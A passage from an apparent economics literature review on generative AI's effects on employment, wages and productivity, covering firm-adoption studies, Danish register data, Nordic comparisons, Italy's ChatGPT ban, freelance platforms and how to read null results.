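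The study's measure of intensity may also favour growing firms. It divides spending in the first three months after adoption by the number of employees in the month before adoption. A firm that hires quickly in those three months buys more subscriptions for its new staff, which raises its measured spending per employee and makes it more likely to count as a heavy spender.

An earlier Ramp study, *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens 2026), found firms replacing outside workers with AI. It looked at firms that had hired people through online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022. More than half of the firms that used these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. The study also grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers before ChatGPT. For each dollar the most reliant group stopped spending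 on freelancers, it spent about 3 cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic. The next most reliant group spent 30 cents more.

The freelance result is easy to overstate. Stevens selected firms because they were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some would have stopped when their projects ended, even without AI. The firms that relied most on freelancers had the most freelance spending to cut. Stevens acknowledges that their freelance spending had also been significantly higher in late 2021, before ChatGPT. Freelancers are not on the payroll, so a firm can drop them while its own headcount grows.

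### Why the studies disagree

Two more studies show falls in employment. Rice and Guerrini count a listed firm as an adopter once its managers describe using AI on two consecutive quarterly earnings calls, and match each adopter to a similar firm in the same sector that never adopted. King's College London economist Bouke Klein Teeselink ranks British firms by how exposed their employees' occupations are to AI, not by whether the firms adopted it, as summarised in the university's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025). This avoids selection into adoption, because a firm doesn't choose its exposure score in response to ChatGPT, but it leaves the comparison open to the same rival causes as the occupation studies.

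| Study | Firms counted as affected by AI | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertised for staff to integrate AI | All other firms in the sample | Junior employment about 9% lower after six quarters |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Heavy spenders on AI | Heavy spenders that adopted later | Employment 10.2% higher over two years |
| Rice and Guerrini | Listed firms whose managers report using AI | Similar listed firms that never adopted | Employment growth 0.7 points a year lower after ChatGPT |
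| King's College London | Firms with highly exposed staff | Firms with less exposed staff | Employment 4.5% lower, junior posts 5.8% lower |

Kharazian and colleagues disagree with Hosseini and Lichtinger over junior staff. The two studies cover different firms and use different signs of AI adoption. The definition of "junior" does not explain the disagreement, because both studies use the same bottom two seniority levels in Revelio's data.

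One difference is that Ramp's heavy spenders are small firms and the integrator recruiters are large. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 finance executives for *AI, productivity, and work* and found that large firms expect AI to reduce their employment, while smaller ones often expect modest growth. Size is not a complete explanation, however, since among listed firms Rice and Guerrini found the clearest slowdown at medium-sized ones and no significant effect at the largest.

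Firms also differ in what they use AI for. Ramp's measure of AI spending includes rented computing power and services for running models, which firms often buy to build AI into products they sell. Such firms may have grown because customers wanted AI products, and the employment gain among heavy spenders is statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software companies. Firms that use AI to do their office work with fewer people would lose employees. Rice and Guerrini find that AI use among listed firms was mostly customer-facing in 2015 and has since moved towards internal operations. They also list a European study by Aldasoro and colleagues among earlier work in which AI raised sales, employment or output per worker. In Rice and Guerrini's own study, adopters showed no significant change in employment before ChatGPT.

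How a firm adopts AI may also matter. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that American firms that deploy AI in whole business functions, or invest in it for their operations, tend to have falling employment. After accounting for this deployment and investment, they found no such association for use by individual workers. These findings fit the result for firms recruiting integrators, but not the growth of Ramp's heavy spenders, unless many of those were building AI products. Researchers could test these explanations by applying the advertisement marker and the payment marker to the same firms.

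### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the four-country survey mentioned above, in which central banks and a university asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. According to NBER's summary, 69% of firms used AI, and more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment over the past three years.

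This conflicts less than it seems to with a 9% fall in junior employment. That fall occurred at 3.7% of firms, so a survey of executives across the whole economy would barely detect it. At an average integrator-recruiting firm, it amounts to under 4% of all staff and comes mostly from hires the firm never made. Executives also can't observe how many people they would have hired without AI, so a finance director who sees 15 unfilled vacancies may attribute them to a weak year.

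Executives expect more change than they have seen. On average, they forecast that AI will cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, with about two thirds of the cut coming from reduced hiring. American executives forecast a cut of 1.2%, while American employees forecast a rise of about 0.5%. The finance executives in the study by Baslandze and colleagues expected a loss of less than 0.4% in 2026. These forecasts reflect plans, which firms often don't carry out, but they suggest that a study with only two or three years of data may have stopped too early.

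### Changes inside the firm

AI could reorganise a firm without changing its total headcount. Hosseini and Lichtinger use a model in which firms divide tasks between juniors and seniors to explain why firms might hire fewer juniors, even though experiments usually find that AI raises beginners' output most. In the model, AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do. It also makes juniors faster at their remaining tasks, so a firm that needs a fairly fixed mix of work needs fewer of them. But AI also lets juniors take over some senior tasks, which increases demand for them. Whether junior jobs fall depends on whether this increase outweighs the first two effects.

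To test this, they had a language model match 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms to standard tasks. After ChatGPT's release, tasks more exposed to AI became rarer in adopters' junior advertisements than in those of other firms, relative to before, but did not become significantly rarer in senior ones. The evidence is fairly weak, because the junior estimate and the difference between juniors and seniors are both close to the usual thresholds for significance. They found no sign that senior tasks were moving into junior jobs.

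Changes in the jobs on offer and changes in their content can be separated arithmetically. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to AI. They split the change in average exposure into three parts:

change = Σ (Δshare × old exposure) + Σ (old share × Δexposure) + Σ (Δshare × Δexposure)

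The sums run over types of job, defined by occupation, industry and seniority, and each share is that type's share of all advertisements. Suppose half of advertisements are for analysts, whose exposure is 0.6, and half are for drivers, whose exposure is 0.2. Analysts' share then falls to 40%, and their exposure falls to 0.5 because employers rewrote the job, while drivers' exposure stays the same. Average exposure falls from 0.40 to 0.32. The shift in shares from analysts to drivers contributes −0.04 and the rewritten job −0.05, while the overlap between the two changes adds back 0.01.

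From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changes in which jobs firms advertised account for 52% of the fall in exposure to AI, and changes in the content of jobs account for 39.5%. For senior jobs, changes in which jobs were advertised account for 70.8% of the fall, while for junior jobs both kinds of change contributed. A study that gives each occupation a fixed exposure score would miss the changes in content.

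Wang and colleagues describe job advertisements from all firms without comparing firms that adopt AI with those that do not, so AI may not have caused these changes. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered, even though AI use kept spreading. Employers may also have begun describing the same jobs differently, especially if they now write their advertisements with a chatbot.

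The effect on the seniority mix is as disputed as the effect on headcount. Among Ramp's heavy spenders, the entry-level share of staff rose by 1.1 percentage points, while among light spenders it fell by 0.5. At highly exposed British firms, the shift towards senior staff raised average pay by more than £1,300. Klein Teeselink warns that firms with fewer juniors may struggle to develop senior staff, but he does not treat his results as proof that AI has replaced anyone. He said in an interview that firms may be holding back on hiring because they don't know whether they will need the people in a few years (Singh 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*). If so, junior hiring could recover once employers are surer of what AI can do, whereas jobs that AI has already taken over would be less likely to come back.

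## Linking surveys of AI use to national registers

Job advertisements and card payments capture only part of a firm's AI use, and neither shows what happened to the workers who used it. National registers track workers' jobs over time. In Denmark, the tax authorities have compiled a monthly record of every job in the country since 2008, with the worker's earnings, hours, occupation and industry. Researchers can follow a person from one employer to the next, or out of work, which a single payroll company's files don't allow. The register does not record whether a worker used a chatbot.

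Humlum and Vestergaard filled this gap with a survey of AI use. Statistics Denmark sent the invitations to the digital mailbox that every Dane has. It chose the recipients from the registers, so it could match each person's answers to their job history.

### How the Danish study works

The survey covers 11 occupations in which chatbots can speed up at least one task: teachers, journalists, software developers, office clerks, accountants, financial advisers, and staff in IT support, customer support, legal work, marketing, and human resources. For each occupation, the researchers randomly selected workplaces and invited everyone there in that occupation, so that several colleagues could describe the same employer. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. The main results use the 2024 round, which covers 7,000 workplaces and includes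 questions about what employers had done about chatbots.

The response rate was about 22%, so AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. The researchers compared respondents with the population on age, earnings, wealth and other characteristics in the registers. They also randomly varied the reward for taking part to check whether people who needed more persuading gave different answers. Neither check revealed a serious problem.

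The worker-level comparison is an event study. In simplified form, it is

earnings(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) × X(i) + β(t) × User(i) + ε(i,t)

where i is the worker and t the month. The term α(i) removes permanent differences between people. X(i) contains occupation, gender, and age and experience in 2022, and its effect λ(t) can change every month, so the regression compares users with similar non-users in the same occupation and month. The coefficient β(t) is the gap between users and non-users relative to the gap in November 2022. The comparison group consists of people who don't use chatbots and whose employers don't encourage them.

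The workplace-level comparison tests whether employment changed differently at workplaces that encourage chatbots than at those that don't. It also corrects a weakness of the worker-level comparison. The survey sampled people who held jobs in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it missed anyone who had already left them for unemployment. Here, the registers let the researchers track everyone who worked at a workplace before ChatGPT, including those who left.

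### Employers' encouragement as a quasi-experiment

People who choose to use chatbots may be more ambitious than their colleagues, and ambitious people's pay tends to grow faster anyway. An employer's policy is less likely to reflect one worker's ambition, since an accountant rarely decides whether her firm encourages chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier draft of the same study, reported that 47% of workers used chatbots without encouragement and 83% with it. If encouragement affects pay only by getting more people to use chatbots, then

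effect of use = difference in pay growth / difference in take-up

Suppose pay had grown by 0.5% more at encouraging workplaces. Only 36 in every 100 workers there use chatbots because of the encouragement, so their pay must have grown by an extra 0.5/0.36, or about 1.4%. Economists call encouragement used this way an instrumental variable.

The calculation assumes that, without chatbots, pay would have grown equally at both kinds of workplace. Encouraging firms are somewhat younger, more productive and more often private, but such characteristics explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. This gives little reason to worry about the characteristics in the registers, but they don't include the quality of management, which could plausibly lead a firm both to adopt new software and to raise pay. Similar trends before November 2022 are better evidence for the assumption,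 though not conclusive. Dividing by 0.36 also magnifies any error. If encouraging firms would have raised pay by an extra 0.5% anyway, the estimated effect of chatbots would be 1.4% even if the true effect were zero.

Encouragement must also affect pay only by getting workers to use chatbots. This is harder to believe, because encouraging employers often provide training as well, and some workers who have never used a chatbot report new work because of AI. Encouragement also raises daily use from 8% to 21%, and some of those daily users would otherwise have used chatbots occasionally. If heavier use raised their pay, the formula would wrongly attribute the gain to new users. Finally, encouragement must not deter anyone who would otherwise use chatbots. Even if all these conditions hold, the estimate applies only to people whose use depends on their employer's encouragement.

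Because workers themselves reported the policies, keen AI users might have been more likely to notice encouragement. The results are similar when the researchers use coworkers' reports instead.

### What changed and what did not

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned 4% more. Both gaps existed before chatbots arrived. With a survey but no earlier earnings records, researchers could easily have mistaken the gaps for an effect of using AI, as some early researchers did with the higher pay of people who used computers in the 1980s.

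After November 2022, users' earnings did not diverge from non-users'. The 2025 draft, which used data to June 2024, ruled out average effects larger than 1%, and effects larger than about 6% in most individual occupations. The 2026 version uses data to December 2024 and rules out average effects larger than 2%, which leaves small effects possible. Its estimates are still close to zero, so the looser bound does not suggest that an effect has begun. Daily chatbot users, people who had adopted chatbots by late 2023, and people who said they saved more than an hour a day also saw no change in earnings or hours. None of the 11 occupations shows a significant effect, although the estimates for individual occupations are imprecise.

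The 2% bound comes from a regression that gives users their own time trend, because their earnings were already growing slightly faster. A trend fitted to the whole period can also absorb part of an effect that builds up gradually. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this happens in their results on changes of occupation, where the same method gives 1.3% of a full-time job, compared with about 4% in the month-by-month estimates for December 2024. For earnings, the month-by-month estimates rule out changes larger than 3%, which is the safer figure to quote for a gradual effect.

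At workplaces that encourage chatbots, total hours changed by no more than 2% relative to other workplaces. Monthly rates of job creation and destruction did not change noticeably, and neither did the hours of people who had worked there before ChatGPT. The early-career result matters most for the American debate. Young people's share of employment in these occupations, about 8%, fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024. But it fell no faster at encouraging workplaces, where the estimates rule out an effect larger than a third of a point. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, so their policies can explain at most

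0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points

of the fall, or just under a quarter. Humlum and Vestergaard call this a small fraction, which is a little generous for an upper limit of that size, but their central estimate is zero.

This compares more AI use with less, since 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where employers took no initiative. The difference would not capture any effect of that informal use on hiring.

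The content of jobs did change. Among users whose employers had taken no initiatives, 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 18% where employers had. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involve producing content, and 35% involve checking AI's output or compliance with rules. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks, which helps explain why recorded hours stayed the same. Workers reported this information themselves, so it is less reliable than the pay records, but no register would contain it.

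Users were also more likely to change occupation. By December 2024 their hours in their latest occupation exceeded those of non-users by 4% of a full-time job, and they had shown no such tendency before ChatGPT. They moved most clearly into IT support and, to a lesser extent, office work, but not into teaching or accountancy, which require long formal training. Switchers' earnings grew by 12 percentage points more than those of other employed Danes.

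Chatbots may have helped these people learn a new job, but people who have just started a new job also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. The 12-point difference doesn't separate these explanations, because the comparison group is all other employed people, most of whom did not change occupation. People who change occupation often do so for better pay, with or without AI. A comparison with non-users who also changed occupation would be more informative.

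### An American survey matched to occupations

This literature has no comparable link between a US survey of AI use and individual job records. Hartley and colleagues instead link US survey and job data by occupation. They surveyed about 25,100 workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026 and calculated the share using generative AI in each of about 85 occupation groups. They related AI use to job advertisements up to February 2025 and to monthly movements out of work up to late 2025.

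They avoid using the survey shares directly, because employers in trouble may push their staff to use AI to save money, which would make AI look harmful. Instead they predict each occupation's use from its beta score, the exposure measure of Eloundou and colleagues:

predicted use = constant + 0.338 × beta score

A straight-line conversion like this changes the units of the result but not the evidence behind it. The estimated effect on job advertisements is −0.090 per unit of exposure, or −0.090/0.338 = −0.266 per unit of predicted use, and the two estimates are equally far from statistical significance. Like the payroll study, this study compares exposed and unexposed occupations. It uses a survey only to make the scale easier to read, so it isn't an independent test of what happens where people use AI.

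For every 10 points of predicted use, job advertisements fell by 2.7% (standard error 2.7) and the monthly rate of moving from work to unemployment rose by 0.14 percentage points (standard error 0.12). Neither change is statistically significant. The researchers say they can rule out anything close to the large-scale displacement people fear. But their confidence interval includes a rise of up to 0.37 percentage points, a third of the monthly rate of about 1.1%. They also can't detect whether firms are hiring fewer beginners, which is where the decline appears in the payroll data.

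One result, which uses Anthropic's exposure score based on observed use, differs from the others. Advertisements fell by 11% for every 10 points of predicted use, a decline significant at the 1% level. Hartley and colleagues discount this result because use may respond to falling demand for labour. The objection is fair, but the same result would appear if observed use identified the affected occupations better.

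### Registers in other countries

Other register studies cover whole populations, so the doubts about which firms the payroll study includes don't apply to them. But none of them has data on who uses AI.

In Sweden, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same employer, as the American researchers did. Employment of people over 50 in exposed jobs rose by 1.3% while that of young people fell. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, applied the American method to private employers and found no such fall. Norway has two studies, Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, and Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*

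| Study | Country | Data to | Ages | Employment in exposed jobs relative to less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodefalk and colleagues | Sweden | June 2025 | 22–25 | −5.5% in the first half of 2025 |
| Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Finland | September 2025 | 22–25 | No fall; if anything, a rise |
| Facius and Iacono | Norway | March 2025 | 22–25 | Small fall, not significant |
| Hernæs and Kostøl | Norway | February 2026 | 21–30 | +2%, not significant |

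The Swedish fall is the strongest support for the American result, but employment in exposed and less exposed jobs was already following different trends in every age group before ChatGPT. For the youngest workers, the earlier trend in exposed jobs was upward, so extending it would make the later fall larger. Lodefalk and colleagues also found that the general fall in job advertisements began with Sweden's first interest-rate rise in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, exposed Swedish employers were slow to replace departing juniors and did not lay off many of them.

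When Facius and Iacono moved the assumed start of AI to an earlier date, their estimates for most age groups were larger than with the true date. This suggests that at least part of the apparent fall is an older trend. Hernæs and Kostøl found that the number of software developers aged 21 to 30 fell rapidly, but that young people across the most exposed fifth of occupations did no worse than those in the least exposed fifth. Anyone who looked only at programmers would see the American pattern in Norway. Hernæs and Kostøl's estimates also moved as much before ChatGPT as after it, so their finding of no difference is as uncertain as a finding of a fall would have been.

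Low use of AI is unlikely to explain the Norwegian result. In 2025, 35% of workers in Norway used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026). Iacono said in an interview for the article that it was too early to know whether effects would come later.

NL Times' *Fewer job opportunities for young people competing with AI* reports a study of the Netherlands by economists at Rabobank, a Dutch bank. They also studied exposure to AI, rating 114 occupations by how easily generative AI could automate them. They found that employment of people under 25 had fallen by 13% in the susceptible occupations.

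### Why the Danish and American results differ

The Danish and American results are more similar than the headlines suggest. Pay has hardly moved in either country, and Denmark has the same decline in employment of young workers seen in American payroll data, in fields including software development, customer support, law and marketing. The results differ only when Humlum and Vestergaard separate employers that encourage chatbot use from those that don't.

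The difference between AI use and AI exposure is therefore the most likely explanation. If AI reduces young people's employment through the employers that adopt it, the decline should be larger at those employers, but in Denmark it isn't. The decline would be the same at adopters and non-adopters if employers everywhere stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, or if the cause was something else, such as a weak market for graduates. The Danish result fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right. Splitting the American payroll data the same way would show whether the 19% gap is also unrelated to adoption, but those data don't identify the firms.

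The closest American evidence comes from Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found fewer juniors at firms that recruited staff to integrate AI. Those firms make up under 4% of their sample, whereas 43% of Danish workplaces encourage chatbot use. Perhaps only firms that reorganise their work around AI hire fewer beginners. If so, the Danish workplaces with the most extensive programmes should show a decline. Those that combined encouragement with their own chatbot and training did not, but these measures change a firm much less than reorganising its work around AI would.

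The difference in the periods studied explains less than one might expect. The Danish data stop in December 2024, while the American data run to June 2026. But the payroll gap between the most and least exposed occupations was already about 13 points among young American workers by 2024. If the effect had only appeared later, they should have looked much like young Danish workers until the end of that year. The Swedish fall accelerated in 2024 and 2025, so later Danish data could still show an effect, but the Finnish and Norwegian studies cover much of 2025 without finding one.

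Much of the apparent conflict between the Danish and American findings arises because they measure different outcomes for different age groups. The best-known Danish finding is about the earnings and hours of people who have jobs, mostly experienced workers, while the American finding is about the number of employed people aged 22 to 25. An effect confined to new hires would leave the Danish averages almost unchanged. It should still change the share of early-career workers at workplaces that encourage AI use, but the Danish estimated effect on that share is also zero.

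No simple account explains the differences between countries. Hiring and firing are about as cheap in Denmark as in the United States. If strict job protection delayed the effect, Sweden should show a smaller effect than Denmark, yet it has a clear fall among young workers. Strict protection might instead make firms more reluctant to hire workers they may not need later. Hernæs and Kostøl cite research across 39 countries in which AI exposure reduced job advertisements more where protection was stricter, but that doesn't explain the lack of an effect in Norway, where protection is strong.

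The studies also measure the gap differently. The American 19% is a raw comparison across firms, whereas the Swedish 5.5% compares jobs within the same employer. The revised American within-employer estimates for the most exposed fifth are 5.3 and 6.8 log points, close to the Swedish figure, though the smaller one isn't significant. The Finnish study used the stricter of the two American rules for choosing firms, which gives the 5.3 estimate. Its result therefore differs from the American one by several points, not the 19 that comparing headline figures would imply.

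## Using bans, launches and staggered rollouts as natural experiments

The Danish register study relied on employers' decisions to encourage AI. In a natural experiment, an outside event, such as a regulator blocking a chatbot in one country, changes who can use AI. Researchers compare people whose access changed with similar people whose access did not.

The event should be unexpected, because a firm that knows a ban is coming can finish urgent work early. It should also change how much people actually use AI. And it should affect some people earlier or more than others, because otherwise there is no comparison group.

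### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In March 2023 a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see other people's chats. Italy's data protection authority decided that OpenAI had broken privacy law, and on 31 March OpenAI cut off users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, note that the press had given no warning and that the regulator acted over privacy, without regard to ChatGPT's economic effects. The ban was therefore unexpected, and the rest of Europe kept access.

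How well the ban blocked access is less certain. Internet users can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, also remained available. Both would make the ban's measured effect smaller than the effect of losing access to AI.

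Kreitmeir and Raschky compared about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, measured by releases (finished versions of a program) from Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation. Such users published a release on about 2.4% of days, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

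In 2024 they replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 users and four working days on either side of the ban. This time they found that the ban had no significant effect on overall output and that less experienced developers became somewhat more active. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users for 16 weeks and found that output fell, most among beginners.

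| Study | Comparison countries | Period | All developers | Less experienced developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Releases down about 50%, for users with an affiliation | No significant change in releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No significant change | Active on 1.9 points more days, from 23.4% |
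| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

The last two studies disagree about whether ChatGPT helped beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that it gave them faulty code they couldn't recognise as faulty, although their estimate for activity is significant only at the 10% level. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short to capture how software projects develop. But in their weekly estimates, Italian output was already 7.9% lower in the first week, the largest fall of the four weeks, so the short window can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also define beginners differently, one as the newest half of accounts and the other as the newest quarter.

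The 6.4% estimate is somewhat fragile. Relative to the comparison countries, Italian output was about 6% higher in the first two weeks of the data than in the week before the ban. None of the differences before the ban is statistically significant, but they raise the baseline. Comparing the ban with only the four weeks before it gives a fall of about 4%. Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether developers switched to Copilot. Output fell by 5.2% in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects whose languages it did not. The researchers treat these figures as similar, and the margins of error overlap, but some switching would produce a smaller fall where Copilot offered full support.

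### Exposed firms during the ban

Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of Italian listed firms with those of similar European firms. They found that the more exposed Italian firms lost around 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones during the ban, while the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

Lost work can't explain a fall of that size. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks would lower its value by about 0.5%. Investors must have been reacting to something longer-lasting, such as the prospect of stricter regulation, or to other news about these industries. The exposed firms' shares also showed no notable rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The 9% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much output firms lost without the chatbot.

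Financial analysts offer a cleaner comparison. Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts inside and outside Italy who covered the same Italian company, so any news about the company reached both groups. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), reports that during Italy's ChatGPT ban, analysts in Italy used less AI, judging by software that detects AI-written text, and issued fewer and less accurate forecasts. This suggests that the ban did restrict AI use in offices, where employers often prohibit VPNs.

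None of these studies measures employment, and a four-week ban could reveal little about it. Most observers expected the service to return, so firms had no reason to hire people to replace it. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so firms had probably not yet reorganised much around it.

### A staggered rollout in customer support

When a company introduces a tool to its staff in stages, the workers still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used such a rollout in *Generative AI at Work* (circulated in 2023, published in 2025) to study an AI assistant introduced among 5,179 customer-support agents. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, the agents became more productive, customers were happier and fewer agents left. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the assistant did little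 for the most skilled.

If managers gave the tool first to teams that were already improving, the estimated effect would include that improvement. Researchers also have to avoid using agents who already have the tool as the comparison group for agents who get it later. The same problem arises when firms adopt at different dates.

The lower turnover may matter more for jobs than the faster work, because it leaves the call centre with fewer vacancies. But the rollout study covers only people who already have jobs, so it can't show what happened to applicants the company no longer needed.

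*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. Agents with the assistant responded faster, and weaker agents again benefited most. However, customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem, and the best agents resolved fewer problems and received lower ratings. The early finding that AI narrows the gap between agents therefore holds up, but part of the narrowing comes from top performers getting worse. Both studies concern assistants that help a human agent. Systems that answer customers alone could affect employment very differently.

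### Freelancers after ChatGPT's launch

ChatGPT's launch surprised most people, but it reached nearly every country at once, so researchers compare kinds of work that a chatbot can do with kinds that it can't. They therefore face the same rival causes as the occupation studies, and the same doubts about November 2022 as a start date. Freelance platforms suit this design better than ordinary employment because contracts are short, so clients can adjust their hiring within weeks, and the platform records each job.

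In an early study of one platform, Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelance writers got 2% fewer jobs after the launch and earned 5.2% less. Earnings per job must have fallen by about 3.3% (0.948/0.98 = 0.967), which suggests that writers took smaller or lower-paid jobs. Counting only jobs would have missed more than half of the loss in earnings.

Later studies report larger effects. A 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports that demand on online labour markets fell by 20 to 50% for replaceable skills such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose. These figures don't necessarily contradict the early ones, because a freelancer who loses translation work can take on other work, so their income may fall much less than demand for translation. Freelancers who switch in this way also create spillovers into the comparison group.

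The results from freelance platforms are the clearest evidence that chatbots have replaced some paid work. But a client can drop a freelancer without notice, severance pay or a manager's objections, so employers of permanent staff would probably react more slowly. Some clients may also have given the work to their own employees, who can now do it with a chatbot. The platform would then record a loss even though somebody else was still paid to do the work.

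### Question-and-answer sites

The same method works for unpaid activities, such as volunteers answering programmers' questions on Stack Overflow. According to a literature review by Bonabi and colleagues, Burtch and colleagues found that the number of questions there fell after ChatGPT's launch, while ChatGPT had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. The review also cites Quinn and Gutt, who found that engagement on a knowledge-sharing site fell and that the remaining questions became more complex.

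This combination fits replacement well, since people would take easy questions to the chatbot and still ask other people the hard ones. A general loss of interest in the site would not obviously make the questions harder. Reddit is an imperfect comparison because some programmers may have moved there, which would hide a fall in Reddit's own activity.

Someone who gets an answer from ChatGPT saves time, but nobody else can find that answer later. A study of individual productivity would miss this loss to others. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite research suggesting that fewer public questions will also leave AI developers with less human-written training material.

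Evidence from the Italian ban on how AI affects cooperation is more mixed. Bonabi and colleagues found that the number of code reviews, bug reports and discussions on GitHub did not change significantly during the ban, but was 9.6% above its earlier level in the four weeks after it. They present the increase as a benefit of access to ChatGPT, but Italians also had access before the ban, so access alone can't explain it. Developers may have been catching up on reviews.

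### From a few weeks to years of diffusion

These events measure short-run effects on the people whose access changed. Even that effect is hard to recover from an average, because many people in the affected group never used the tool or found a way round the ban:

average effect = share who used ChatGPT × share of users who lost access × effect on each of them

An average fall of 6.4% in Italian developers' output during the ChatGPT ban could mean that the tool was very useful to a few of them or slightly useful to nearly all, because the GitHub data don't record how many used it or how many evaded the ban. If 40% used it and half of those evaded the ban, only 20% lost access, and each of them would have produced 32% less. If 80% used it and nobody evaded the ban, each user would have produced 8% less.

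The effect of several years of use could be larger or smaller. Firms need time to redesign jobs around a tool, which a four-week event can't capture, and the models have improved greatly since 2023. But some early losses may fade as freelancers and employees learn to do other work. The evidence is also thin, especially for work other than programming. Even for programming, only two of the 14 productivity studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) are natural experiments.

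### What happens when access ends

Most research on AI observes people gaining access to it. Bans and service outages are rare cases where researchers can see whether an effect reverses. The Italian developers' average output was back to its earlier level within four weeks of ChatGPT's return, but Bonabi and colleagues report that beginners had not fully recovered.

Outages offer repeated tests of AI's effects, and Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT's to study financial markets in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to a summary by SMU, the researchers' university in Singapore. The outages were unexpected and hard to get around, but they affected everyone, so the comparison is with the same market at other times. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT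 can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades had begun to follow the signals an AI system would draw from the news, and that this alignment weakened during outages.

A fall in output when access ends doesn't show whether people have become dependent on AI. For example, a worker who produces 100 reports alone and 110 with a chatbot should fall back to 100 without it. If the worker has lost practice and falls to 90, AI has had an effect that lasts after access ends. Bonabi and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which learners who had practised with a language model did worse in a later exam without it than learners who had never had it.

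To test for this dependence, researchers need data from before people had AI, while they had it and after they lost it. The Italian developer studies begin in February or March 2023, after ChatGPT launched, so they can't show whether the ban returned developers to their old output or pushed them below it. GitHub's public records go back much further, so researchers could extend the comparison to the years before the launch.

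## Judging what a finding of no effect can rule out

Several of the studies so far found that AI had little or no effect on jobs or pay. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, has likewise seen no significant impact on the American labour market yet, based on 18 months of the company's own research.

A null result is an estimate that can't be statistically distinguished from zero. A study of AI may produce one because AI has no effect, because the effect is too small for the data to show, or because the effect hasn't happened yet. To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs to know how large an effect the study could have detected, which people it averaged over, and how long after AI's arrival its data end.

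### The smallest effect a study can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that would have a stated chance, usually 80%, of producing a statistically significant estimate. J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, uses this definition. At the usual 5% significance level, the formula is

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

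An estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and one in five falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of it. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, four in five estimates will therefore be significant.

A reader can use any published standard error or confidence interval to calculate which effects a study can rule out. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) does this from the standard error of a finished experiment on software downloads. In the American Community Survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The confidence interval for that difference runs from −5.5 to +1.1 points.

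- Half the width of the interval is (5.5 + 1.1) / 2 = 3.3 points.
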